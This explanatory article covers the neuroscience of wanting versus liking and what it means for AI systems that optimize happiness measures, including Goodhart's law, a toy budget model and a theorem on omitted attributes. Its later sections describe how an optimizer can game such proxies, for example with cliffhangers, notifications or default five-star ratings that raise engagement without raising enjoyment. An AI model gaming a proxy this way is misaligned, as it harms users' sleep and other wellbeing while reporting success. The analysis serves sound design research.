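# Happiness measures as targets for AI when wanting and liking separate

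## Wanting, liking and learning, and what happens when a measure becomes a target

Happiness measures are observable signals used as proxies for how happy a person is, such as a rating out of five, hours spent with an app, a smile, a heart rate or a pattern of brain activity. An AI system built to make people happy has to rely on such signals because no instrument measures happiness directly. Its designers choose one or more of them, and the system searches for whatever raises the number.

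How well a happiness measure works as a target depends on what it tracks. Since the late 1980s, affective neuroscientists, who study the brain basis of emotion and motivation, have gathered evidence that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. In everyday life the two mostly rise and fall together, so a measure of one can usually stand in for the other. But if something increases one without changing the other, a measure of the first becomes a poor guide to the second.

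### Three components of reward

Someone walking past a bakery smells fresh bread, goes in, buys a roll and eats it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that the reward in such an episode has several components, which experimenters can separate by intervening in the brain. Liking is the pleasure of the reward when it arrives, here the taste of the roll, whether or not the person reports it. Wanting, technically called incentive salience, is the pull of the reward or of a cue for it, here the smell of the bread. It turns a neutral piece of information into something that grabs attention and that an animal will work to get. Learning consists of the associations and predictions about reward that come from experience, such as knowing the next morning that this street has a bakery that opens at seven.

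Wanting in this sense differs from a considered wish. A smoker can sincerely intend to quit and still feel the pull of a lit cigarette. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts 'wanting' in quotation marks to distinguish this pull from considered desires. People usually feel the pull toward things they also wish for, and it makes the wish more urgent.

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a cycle in which wanting dominates while a person seeks a reward and liking dominates while they consume it. Learning can happen at any point in the cycle.

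The traditional measures of reward in animals are how much they eat, which of two things they choose and how hard they work at a lever. Berridge and Robinson point out that all of these measure wanting. Experimenters inferred liking from these measures by assuming that an animal wants a thing exactly as much as it likes it, and an experiment that relies on this assumption cannot test it.

### The taste reactivity test

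The solution was a test in which the animal does nothing to get the food. In the early 1970s Jacob Steiner described the faces that human infants make when they taste something sweet or bitter. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted the idea for rats in 1978. Grill (2014) recalled in *Ingestive Classics* that part of the motive was the difficulty of explaining why a treatment makes rats eat less. There are several possible explanations, and if a rat never approaches the food, the experimenter has little evidence for choosing between them.

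To measure liking in a rat, the experimenter implants a thin tube that opens inside its mouth, lets it recover, and then pumps in liquid, typically a millilitre over one minute. A camera films the rat's face from below using a mirror. An observer who does not know which treatment the rat had then watches the video in slow motion and counts movements. Sugar water makes rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws, which counts as liking. Bitter quinine makes them gape, shake their heads and rub their chins, which counts as disgust. Apes, monkeys and human infants make related faces, though the more distantly related a species is to us, the less its expressions resemble ours.

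Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, give two kinds of evidence that a rat's tongue protrusion is more than a reflex to sugar. First, different tastes can produce the same facial reaction: rats react to weak salt water much as they do to sugar, and they prefer both to plain water. Second, a rat's reaction to the same taste can change. Hunger increases liking reactions to sugar and a full stomach reduces them. Very salty water normally makes a rat gape, but a rat short of salt licks its lips at it. If an experimenter pairs a sweet taste with nausea, the rat afterwards reacts to that taste with disgust.

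However, *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain still make these faces, as do infants who lack most of the forebrain, so the basic movements evidently come from the brainstem. But Castro and colleagues report that such rats no longer adjust their reactions according to how hungry they are and cannot learn a taste aversion. An intact rat's face therefore carries information that the reflex alone would not.

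These findings do not establish what a rat feels. Berridge holds that liking is a core reaction that normally gives rise to conscious pleasure but can also occur without it. The test also covers only tastes, so extending its results to the enjoyment of a conversation or a film is an inference that needs support from studies of people.

### Taking dopamine away and adding it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Roy Wise had made the best-known case for this view. Animals given drugs that block dopamine gradually stop working for food, as though they no longer enjoyed it.

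Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989), in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia*, tested the idea using rats' facial reactions to tastes. They injected rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating, but their reactions to tastes were essentially unchanged. This contradicted both current explanations of why they stopped. If the loss of dopamine removed pleasure, the reactions should have shifted from liking toward disgust. If it dulled the response to stimulation in general, the rats should have shown fewer reactions of every sort. Berridge had expected dopamine to matter for liking, and he later wrote that such results came "to my initial surprise and disappointment".

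A single null result leaves some doubt because the test might have been too insensitive to detect a change. Berridge and Robinson's 1998 paper partly addressed this doubt. Its rats had lost up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two regions deep in the forebrain, but they still reacted normally to sugar and quinine. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats and does not work through dopamine, increased their liking reactions, so the test could still detect a change. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, add that rats with this degree of loss never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward.

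The same rats helped to separate learning from wanting. After the experimenters paired a sweet taste with illness, the rats gaped at it, which showed that they had learned a new dislike with almost no dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain* recounts later work with a matching result in mice that make no dopamine and do not seek food. After caffeine roused them by some other route, the mice learned where the food was in a T-shaped maze. They showed this learning on a later day, once the drug L-dopa had restored their dopamine. These experiments establish only that some reward learning can happen without dopamine. Whether dopamine plays a part in reward learning in a normal brain has long been debated.

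Peciña and colleagues (2003) tested the opposite intervention, adding dopamine, in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*. They used mice with a mutation that slows the removal of dopamine from the gaps between neurons, leaving about 70 percent more of it there than usual. Mutant and ordinary mice ran down an alley toward a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants left the start box sooner, and during training they paused about a tenth as often as ordinary mice and seldom turned back. Once the researchers subtracted the pauses and detours, the mutants ran no faster than ordinary mice. In their home cages, the mutants ate about a fifth more.

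The mice then tasted sugar solutions of three strengths. Sweeter solutions drew more liking reactions overall, as they should if the measure works, but the mutants never reacted more positively than ordinary mice. At the sweetest strength they reacted somewhat less positively. The study has two weaknesses. The mutants learned the alley sooner and ordinary mice eventually caught up, so faster learning could explain part of the mutants' lead. A mutation that an animal carries from conception may also change more than its dopamine.

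An older experiment avoids the second problem. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran a current through electrodes in rats' lateral hypothalamus, a region that researchers had long regarded as a feeding centre. The rats ate more than four times as much while the current was on, but their faces showed no sign that it made food taste better, contrary to what some researchers had proposed. If anything, they showed slightly more disgust at sugar.

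### Where opioids raise liking

If dopamine does not produce liking, something else must. Opioids were a good candidate because morphine was already known to increase rats' liking reactions to sugar. A group at the University of Michigan searched the medial shell, a part of the nucleus accumbens, for the place where opioids have this effect. A rat's medial shell has a volume of just under three cubic millimetres.

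The researchers fitted 44 rats with injection tubes at staggered positions, so that together the tips covered the shell. They then injected tiny doses of a drug that activates one type of opioid receptor. Each rat took a taste reactivity test to measure liking and, on another day, spent an hour with a weighed dish of food to measure eating, so both measurements came from the same spot in the same brain. The researchers also stained brain tissue for a protein that neurons make after being active, and the stain suggested that the drug acted within about half a millimetre of the tip.

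The drug roughly tripled liking reactions to sugar at one site of about a cubic millimetre, toward the front and top of the shell, and increased them nowhere else in the shell. But it increased eating at nearly every site, by a factor of two to eight according to Castro and colleagues' summary. Injections toward the back of the shell suppressed liking reactions, yet the rats ate more than four times their usual amount. An experimenter who measured only food intake would have counted that site as a success and missed the drop in liking.

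Researchers call the small liking site a hedonic hotspot, and they have since found others. One in the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring structure, measures about 0.8 cubic millimetres, and the same opioid drug in the other half of that structure reduces liking. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, list others in the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the brainstem, and add one in the olfactory tubercle, just below the accumbens. The Michigan group had previously used a few tubercle sites as controls and seen no effect there, so the liking system may seem small partly because of where researchers have looked so far.

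The known liking hotspots are small areas within a much larger circuit that generates wanting. Berridge describes the wanting circuitry as large and robust, and the liking network as small and relatively fragile. Ordinary enjoyment of sugar survived the near-total loss of dopamine, but increases in liking are easily blocked. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, injecting the hotspot with anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the brain makes, raised liking reactions by about 28 percent on average. Adding an opioid blocker to the same injection cancelled the gain, although the blocker alone left normal liking intact. Raising liking seems to require several chemical signals to act together in the right place, while raising wanting requires much less.

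This asymmetry suggests that a system searching for ways to raise a signal will find ways to raise wanting more often than ways to raise liking. But that conclusion extrapolates a long way from rats. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cautions that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or a condition such as addiction. The experiments above fit that description, since they relied on a toxin, a mutation, an electrode and drugs in the brain. Drug studies in people agree with the rodent results, but a chatbot or a video feed can use only words, images and timing. The rodent work establishes that wanting and liking can separate, but not how far software could separate them.

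### When a measure becomes a target

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot measure well. A happiness proxy is a signal used in place of happiness. Proxies are unavoidable, and most are useful until someone tries to increase them.

The share of operations that succeed is a sensible proxy for a surgeon's skill. But *Don't follow the leader* gives the example of surgeons in Britain, who have reportedly tried to avoid the most complex operations since their success rates began appearing in public league tables. To see why that would be tempting, suppose a surgeon performs 80 routine operations a year with a 98 percent success rate and 20 difficult ones with an 80 percent rate, for an overall rate of 94.4 percent. Years of practice might raise the rate for difficult operations to 85 percent, which would raise the overall rate to 95.4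 percent. Refusing the difficult cases would raise it to 98 percent within a year without making the surgeon any more skilled.

Economists and social scientists know this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the version that people usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building less-flawed metrics* attributes nearly identical wording to Keith Hoskin and suggests that the social scientist Donald Campbell saw the problem first. It also distinguishes two ideas that the slogan combines. Campbell noticed that people exploit the metrics that others apply to them, while Goodhart's point was that a statistical relationship observed under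 one set of rules may not hold when the rules change, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

Goodhart's version is more useful for AI because a system needs no intent to deceive. It only has to try many actions and keep those that raise the number. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely the system searches for such actions. The Goodhart effect is the loss of a measure's link to what it stood for once the measure becomes a target. Software that tests thousands of variations on millions of people exerts far more pressure than a surgeon who glances at the league table once a year, and it is far more likely to find the equivalent of refusing difficult patients. For a happiness proxy, the equivalent is a loophole, meaning a way to raise the proxy without raising liking. If the proxy follows wanting, anything that raises wanting alone is a loophole, and researchers had little difficulty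 finding such things in rats.

The signals that a designer could choose from fall into five families:

- engagement and choice, such as time spent, return visits and what people pick when they have alternatives
- self-reported satisfaction and approval, such as star ratings, thumbs-up buttons and survey answers
- facial expressions, smiles above all
- physiological and wearable signals, such as heart rate and the sweatiness of the skin
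- neural markers, meaning brain activity that researchers associate with pleasure

Each of these measures has some connection with happiness in ordinary conditions. Anyone choosing among them needs to know which still tracks liking when an AI optimizes for it.

Liking is the standard for that comparison because it is the component experimenters have managed to measure separately from wanting, and because few people would call an assistant successful if it made users return more often without enjoying themselves more. People disagree about whether pleasure is all there is to happiness. Hedonists hold that a happy life is one with a good balance of pleasure over pain. Others think that happiness also requires satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or consists mainly of such satisfaction. On their view, a proxy could track liking perfectly and still miss part of what matters.

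## Which component of reward each happiness measure tracks

Economists ran into a version of this problem before AI designers did. For Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, "utility" meant pleasure and pain. Economists today mostly use the word for the weight that an outcome carries in a decision, which they infer from what people choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that these two quantities can differ, and they distinguished four kinds of utility:

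- Decision utility is the weight of an outcome in a choice. Researchers infer it from what people pick or how much they will pay.
- Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels while it is happening. People can report it moment by moment.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad a person later judges the whole episode to have been.
- Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects a future experience to be.

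The paper shows how decision utility and experienced utility can differ by describing a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives a painful shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is equally likely to use either toaster. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

Ordinary memory can also lead people to choose more pain. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people twice held a hand in painfully cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the long one, although it involved more total pain.

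The pain ratings participants gave throughout, on a scale from 0 to 14, suggest why. Remembered utility roughly follows the average of an episode's most intense moment and its end. For 21 participants, pain clearly fell during the extra half minute, from a mean of 8.5 to 4.4. If their pain peaked at the 60-second mark, the average of peak and end is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, so the long trial left a milder memory. Seventeen of these 21 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 whose pain had not clearly fallen.

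Duration hardly mattered in these studies. Among patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, the average of peak and end discomfort had a correlation of 0.67 with their later rating of the procedure, while duration had a correlation of 0.03. The episodes studied were all short and passive, and none mixed pleasure with pain, so the peak-end rule may not hold for a month of using an app. But a score that users give at the end of a session measures remembered utility, and a system might raise it by improving only the ending.

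Kahneman and colleagues also worked out what an accurate total would look like. They assumed that a neutral stretch of experience adds nothing, that improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and that swapping one part for a better part makes the whole better. It follows that the total utility of an episode is

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the momentary rating at time t, and v converts ratings into amounts. v never falls as the rating rises, and it is zero for a neutral moment. The order of the moments doesn't affect the total. The formula needs a rating for every moment, whereas a single star rating reduces the whole curve to one number. Each momentary rating must already include the effects of what came before, such as boredom.

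### From kinds of utility to a table of measures

In a 2014 chapter, Kent Berridge and John O'Doherty matched these utilities to the components of reward. They paired wanting with decision utility, liking with experienced utility, and learning with remembered and predicted utility, since memories and expectations come from past experience. Berridge and Aldridge had earlier adopted the same four kinds of utility from Kahneman and colleagues. If the match is right, a cue can push decision utility above predicted utility, so a person feels drawn to something they neither remember enjoying nor expect to enjoy.

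Decision utility does not match wanting exactly, because it also covers other influences on choice, such as budgets and considered plans.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) applied the distinction between wanting and liking to value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value and act on it. Economists and decision theorists usually represent values with a utility function, which ranks options so as to reproduce a person's choices. Sotala objected that such a function leaves out inner experience, so it treats something a person only wants the same as something they also like.

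Sotala describes a game in which a child points at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule. A function fitted to their behaviour would imply that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala chose to focus on liking, on the intuition that our most important values involve it, but called this a preliminary conjecture.

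In economics, if value is defined as whatever choices reveal, the claim that people choose what they value most can never be false. Foxall (2023), in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, reports the argument that brain activity makes the claim testable because researchers can measure it separately from choice. That may solve the economists' problem, but it does not provide a measure of liking. If researchers identify a brain signal by its correlation with choices, the signal is likely to track whatever the choices track, including wanting.

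The table below applies these distinctions to seven measures. The entries are rough judgements based on what each measure records, and "learning" includes memories and expectations.

| Measure | Wanting | Liking | Learning | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | Strong | Indirect | Strong | Price, defaults, considered plans, which options are on offer |
| Time spent | Strong | Some | Some, through habit | Lack of alternatives, tasks that take longer than they should |
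| Immediate rating | Some | Strong | Some | Politeness, the wording of the question, how a person uses the scale |
| Life satisfaction | Weak | Indirect | Strong | Comparison with other people, personal standards, mood on the day |
| Smile | Some, in anticipation | Some | Weak | Manners, company, strongly unpleasant events |
| Heart rate | Some | Some | Weak | Exercise, caffeine, fear |
| Brain activity | Depends on the region | Depends on the region | Depends on the region | Attention, movement, the task in the scanner |

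The row for brain activity varies because neighbouring regions track different components of reward. *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions* compared two regions in people who rated how much they wanted and liked rewards. It found that activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, followed both ratings, while activity in the pallidum followed only the liking ratings. Both results depend on how accurately the ratings measure wanting and liking.

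### Changing one component to see which measures follow

An entry in the table needs more support than a plausible account of what the measure records. A better test is to change one component, hold the others as steady as possible, and see which measures change. A good measure of liking should rise when liking rises and stay the same when only wanting changes.

Correlations from ordinary conditions cannot replace this test because people mostly want what they like. In *Touch Satiety*, an experiment on repeated stroking of the skin, 29 people rated how pleasant the touch was and how much they wanted more of it. Their average answers to the two questions correlated at 0.91. One would expect a high correlation whether wanting and liking really rose and fell together or both questions measured the same judgement.

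Researchers could run the test in rodents by destroying dopamine neurons or injecting a drug into a cubic millimetre of tissue. In healthy people, they mostly have to rely on pills, which affect the whole brain. They usually block dopamine in one group and opioids in another. If people respond as rats do, blocking dopamine should reduce wanting but not liking, while blocking opioids should reduce both.

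*Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) reports a human experiment designed to resemble the rodent work as closely as possible. Forty-two volunteers took the dopamine blocker amisulpride, 44 took the opioid blocker naltrexone and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. The rewards were chocolate milk of different strengths and gentle strokes on the forearm at different speeds.

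On each trial, a volunteer learned which reward was available, rated how much they wanted it, and squeezed a handgrip to improve their chance of getting it. A weak squeeze made them more likely to get the version they had ranked lowest. After receiving a reward, they rated how much they liked it. Electrodes on the face recorded activity in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile and the one that draws the brows into a frown.

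The drugs changed some of these measures and left others alone:

- Effort for food fell with both drugs. The average score was about 80 with the placebo, 75 with amisulpride and 74 with naltrexone. Effort for touch did not differ reliably between the groups.
- The frown muscle was more active with both drugs when food was announced.
- Ratings of wanting and liking did not change with either drug.
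- The smile muscle became more active as reported liking rose in the placebo group, and less active as it rose in the naltrexone group.

The result for smiles is the closest human counterpart to the rodent findings, but it is tentative. It was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a separate Bayesian analysis supported it. The amisulpride group fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment does not show that opioids, but not dopamine, affect smiling. Korb and colleagues also note that they used a fairly low dose of amisulpride, which can increase dopamine signalling at even lower doses, and that their groups were too small to detect small effects.

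Even if the smile result is right, it doesn't show which measure tracks liking. Naltrexone changed how smiles related to reported liking, while the reports themselves stayed the same. Either the drug reduced liking and the ratings failed to detect it, or it didn't and the smile muscle gave a false signal. Deciding between these would take another measure of liking that researchers already had reason to trust.

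Other drug studies have had inconsistent results. In a randomized, placebo-controlled trial, *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* found that naltrexone reduced wanting but not liking, and that amisulpride had no robust effect on behaviour. Based on the rodent results, naltrexone should have reduced liking and amisulpride should have reduced wanting. *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* tested morphine, which activates opioid receptors, whereas naltrexone blocks them. Participants squeezed harder for a touch they preferred, so the effort task detected differences in motivation. But morphine had no significant effect on how hard they squeezed or on their facial muscles.

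### Dopamine and the pleasure of music

The strongest challenge to a clean split between wanting and liking in people comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues (2019) tested 27 people in three sessions. Each person took a different treatment in each session: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine; or a placebo. Everyone took all three, so differences between individuals could not explain the results.

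In its announcement of the study, the University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience said that participants listened to their favourite songs and to ten pop songs that the researchers had picked. They rated their pleasure as they listened and again for each song as a whole. To measure motivation, the researchers asked participants how much of their own money they would pay for each song. Sensors recorded changes in skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

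Levodopa raised both pleasure and motivation compared with the placebo, and risperidone lowered both. Risperidone also made it harder for people to experience chills, the shivers some listeners get at the high point of a piece of music. If dopamine contributed only to wanting, pleasure ratings should not have changed.

One explanation is that dopamine does contribute to liking when the reward is abstract. Much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipating what comes next, unlike the pleasure of sugar on a rat's tongue. Another is that the ratings and skin sensors partly measured wanting or arousal. In a comparison task where participants won or lost money, their skin responses changed in the same direction as their responses to music. That fits a general effect on arousal, though it does not rule out an effect on pleasure. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*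 (Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to link the D1 dopamine receptor to music listening. This is evidence that music engages dopamine, but it does not settle whether the dopamine contributes to wanting or liking.

A designer faces the same problem under both explanations. When dopamine changed, the amount people would pay and the pleasure they reported changed together. If a system produced a similar change through its choice and timing of songs, comparing the two measures would not show whether it had increased liking or only wanting.

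### Doubts about the human measures

Some critics doubt that these tasks measure wanting and liking at all. Havermans (2011), in *You say it's liking, I say it's wanting*, considered research on eating, where many experiments use one task to measure "liking" for food and another to measure "wanting" it. To validate such a pair, researchers need to show that the tasks' results separate in a situation where the theory predicts that wanting and liking will separate.

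The theory predicts that wanting and liking separate after sensitization, a lasting increase in the brain's response to reward cues that drugs of abuse can cause. But Havermans found no data showing that overeating is likely to cause sensitization. Without such evidence, a difference between two task scores could mean that one tracks wanting and the other liking, or only that the tasks differ in some other way. Havermans concluded that researchers should keep measuring appetite and how good food tastes, and that it is unimportant which of these is "really" wanting or liking.

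Other appetite researchers replied that this was a selective reading of the evidence, but agreed that the terminology needed clarifying. Later drug studies have not resolved the difficulty. Korb and colleagues expected naltrexone to reduce liking largely because of results from animals. If naltrexone does not change a human measure of liking, the measure may be poor, the dose may be too small, or the animal result may not apply to people.

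In a 2016 review, Eva Pool and colleagues found that most human studies defined wanting and liking in ways that fit the animal research, but numerous studies measured wanting in much the same way that others measured liking. They suggested that expected pleasantness was a major cause. Someone who is shown a picture of a chocolate bar and asked how much they want it may imagine eating it and answer according to how pleasant that would be. The answer then reflects predicted utility. It might not reflect the urge the picture triggers, and it cannot reflect the pleasure of eating, since the person has not eaten anything. Asking how much they "like" the pictured bar could produce the same answer in the same way.

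These criticisms weaken the table's entries for ratings more than its entries for behaviour. A rating counts as evidence about liking only if the person gives it during the experience or very soon after. When people say in advance which of two features they would enjoy more, their answers measure their expectations rather than their liking.

Havermans's advice not to worry about labels makes sense for a study of diets, where the aim is to predict how much people eat. It is less helpful for choosing an AI system's target, because there the label predicts how the measure will fail. For example, if a rating mostly reflects expected pleasure, a system can raise it by making attractive promises.

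### A proposal to learn liking, wanting and approving separately

In 2018 Nandi and co-authors proposed that an AI system should learn three types of preference separately instead of inferring everything from behaviour: liking, wanting and approving. Liking and wanting have roughly the meanings used here, and approving means endorsing something on reflection. Someone on a diet may like and want chocolate without approving of eating it. A person may also like and approve of a neglected hobby but rarely want to start.

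The method starts with a list of defined states, such as the possible arrangements of a living room that a household robot looks after. For liking, the system records people's faces as they go about their lives, classifies the expressions and converts them into a number for each state. For wanting, it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain what people do. For approving, it asks people to give each state a number. The system then puts the three sets of numbers on a common scale and merges them. The merging rules raise separate questions, but the scheme also depends on each source of data tracking its assigned component.

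The clearest problem is with using behaviour as a measure. The proposal gives work as an example of something that people approve of but neither like nor want. Yet many people work eight hours a day, so inverse reinforcement learning applied to their behaviour would infer that work is highly rewarding to them. The technique would count the effects of duty and the need for money as wanting unless its designers specified how to remove them.

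Using the facial data requires a different assumption, that an expression is a response to the state in which the camera recorded it. A person who smiles in a tidy living room may be smiling at a message on their phone. The approval scores are open to the confusion that Pool and colleagues described, because a person rating a description of a state may be predicting how pleasant the state would be. The proposal also lists questionnaires as a possible measure of liking, so the same kind of answer could count toward either component depending on how the designers worded the question.

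Putting the measures on a common scale also assumes that equal scores matter equally to the person. Rescaling can give the broadest smile and the strongest urge the same number, but it provides no evidence for that assumption. Kahneman and colleagues could compare moments because all their ratings concerned one quantity and shared a neutral point. Facial expressions, actions and approval have no obvious neutral point in common.

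Nandi and co-authors presented the scheme as a starting point. They suggested a small trial in which researchers would collect all three kinds of data, let a learning system optimize the merged score, and observe what it did. To find out whether people liked the results, the researchers would also need a measure of liking that the system was not optimizing.

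## Why measures that agree come apart under optimization

In the experiment on stroking the skin, people's ratings of wanting and liking correlated at 0.91. The choice of which rating to use as a target can still matter, because the correlation describes situations people have already been in, while an optimizer searches for new ones. What it finds depends largely on what is easiest to change, as a small model with made-up numbers illustrates.

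### The budget model

Suppose an app can affect its user in two ways. It can raise liking by L units, perhaps by finding better films, or raise wanting by W units, perhaps with cliffhangers and notifications. Its designers see only engagement, which both raise equally:

engagement = L + W

The first improvements are the easiest, so the effort needed grows with the square of the amount. A given amount of liking also takes four times as much effort as the same amount of wanting:

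effort = (4L² + W²) / 2

The app has 10 units of effort to divide between liking and wanting. Engagement is highest when a little more effort would raise it by the same amount whether it went into liking or wanting. At the margin, a unit of liking takes 4L units of effort and a unit of wanting takes W, so W must equal 4L. Substituting this into the effort formula gives 10L² = 10, so L = 1, W = 4 and engagement is 5. If the app had put all its effort into liking, L would have been √5, or about 2.24.

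If the extra wanting has no other consequences, the user still gains one unit of liking compared with having no app, so optimizing engagement helps, though it achieves less than half of the possible gain. The harm therefore comes from what the wanting displaces, not from the separation between wanting and liking itself. If each unit of wanting takes away 0.3 units of good elsewhere in the user's life, such as sleep or time with friends, the app's true value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, and the user would be better off without it.

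The result is sensitive to how much more effort liking is assumed to take than wanting. In the table, only this assumption varies, while the budget stays at 10 and the displacement at 0.3.

| Cost of liking relative to wanting | Liking | Wanting | True value when the app maximizes engagement | True value when it maximizes liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.21 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 3.65 | 0.73 | 3.16 |
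| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | −0.20 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 4.22 | −0.74 | 1.58 |

In general, the user loses when the effort ratio times the displacement exceeds 1. With a displacement of 0.3, that happens when raising liking takes more than about 3.3 times as much effort as raising wanting.

Liking rises with engagement in every row, and it would keep rising if the budget grew. A designer who checked only whether the two moved in the same direction would find nothing wrong, because neither measures what is lost.

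If each unit of engagement displaces the same amount of value, the app either helps at every budget or harms at every budget. For it to help at first and harm later, the amount displaced per unit must grow. The first hour with an app might replace an hour of dull television, and the fourth might replace sleep. If the loss is 0.05W² instead of 0.3W, the true value is 0.3 at a budget of 2.5, 0.2 at 10, and −1.2 at 40, while engagement doubles at each step.

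### Is wanting really cheaper to raise?

The figure of four is an illustration, not an estimate, but the rodent experiments suggest that wanting is easier to raise than liking, at least by acting directly on the brain.

But an app needs different resources from an experimenter with a needle. It needs computing, design work and enough tests to find a variation that succeeds, and nobody can estimate these from the volume of a brain region. A good joke raises liking without much effort. The model also assumes that liking and wanting are raised separately, whereas the opioid drug raised both at the rats' liking hotspot. If most of what an app can do raises both together, maximizing engagement will produce more liking than the model predicts.

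However, it is plausibly harder for software, too, to raise liking than wanting. Cues are enough to trigger wanting, and software can produce unlimited cues such as previews, badges and alerts. To raise liking, it has to deliver something the person enjoys. The biology does not show whether raising liking is more than 3.3 times as hard as raising wanting, or support any other particular ratio. The difficulty of raising each may also change with repeated exposure. Estimating the ratio would require an experiment that varied how strongly a real system optimized and measured wanting and liking separately in its users.

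### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a rating is liking plus random error, the highest-rated option tends to have a large upward error. Suppose a music app picks the top-rated song, and half of the variation in ratings comes from liking and half from passing moods and accidental taps. A song rated four points above average would then be only about two points more enjoyable than average. Any inexact measure has this problem, but the top-rated song is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since a designer who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount them. Songs with fewer ratings need a larger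 discount.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among people who use an app for between ten minutes and an hour a day, more time may go with more enjoyment, but that is little evidence about people who use it for ten hours. The designers may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line through the observed part of a curve, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to withstand. This kind is harder to anticipate because the data from ordinary use show no problem.

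Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the link between the proxy and the goal. People who enjoy an app remember to open it, so the number of visits is evidence of enjoyment. If a notification prompts them to open it whether they enjoy it or not, visits are no longer evidence of enjoyment. The crudest intervention is to set the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades or an app fills in five stars by default. An intervention can also act on a cause shared by the proxy and the goal. For example, company makes people smile more and enjoy themselves more. If a system arranged company for everyone, its users might well be happier, but the remaining differences in how much they smile would mostly reflect manners and temperament.

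Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If a platform ranked videos by how much viewers smiled, video makers would soon learn to start their videos with kittens to rank higher. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect in this category. It is named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In the cobra effect, someone with an incentive to raise a measure finds a cause of it that the person who set the incentive overlooked. In the budget model, the app corresponds to the cobra breeders, and wanting is the overlooked cause.

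More data of the same sort helps with noise but much less with the other three, because data from ordinary use contain few extreme cases and no record of untried interventions.

### When a proxy leaves something out

In the budget model, the displacement was an assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derived a similar loss from the fact that resources are limited. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, which could include enjoyment, sleep and friendship, and they assume that:

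- the person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute
- more of any attribute uses up more of a limited stock of resources
- every attribute has a lowest possible level
- the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one
- the system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go

Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute, say sleep, were above its minimum. The system could reduce sleep slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the system had not yet maximized it.

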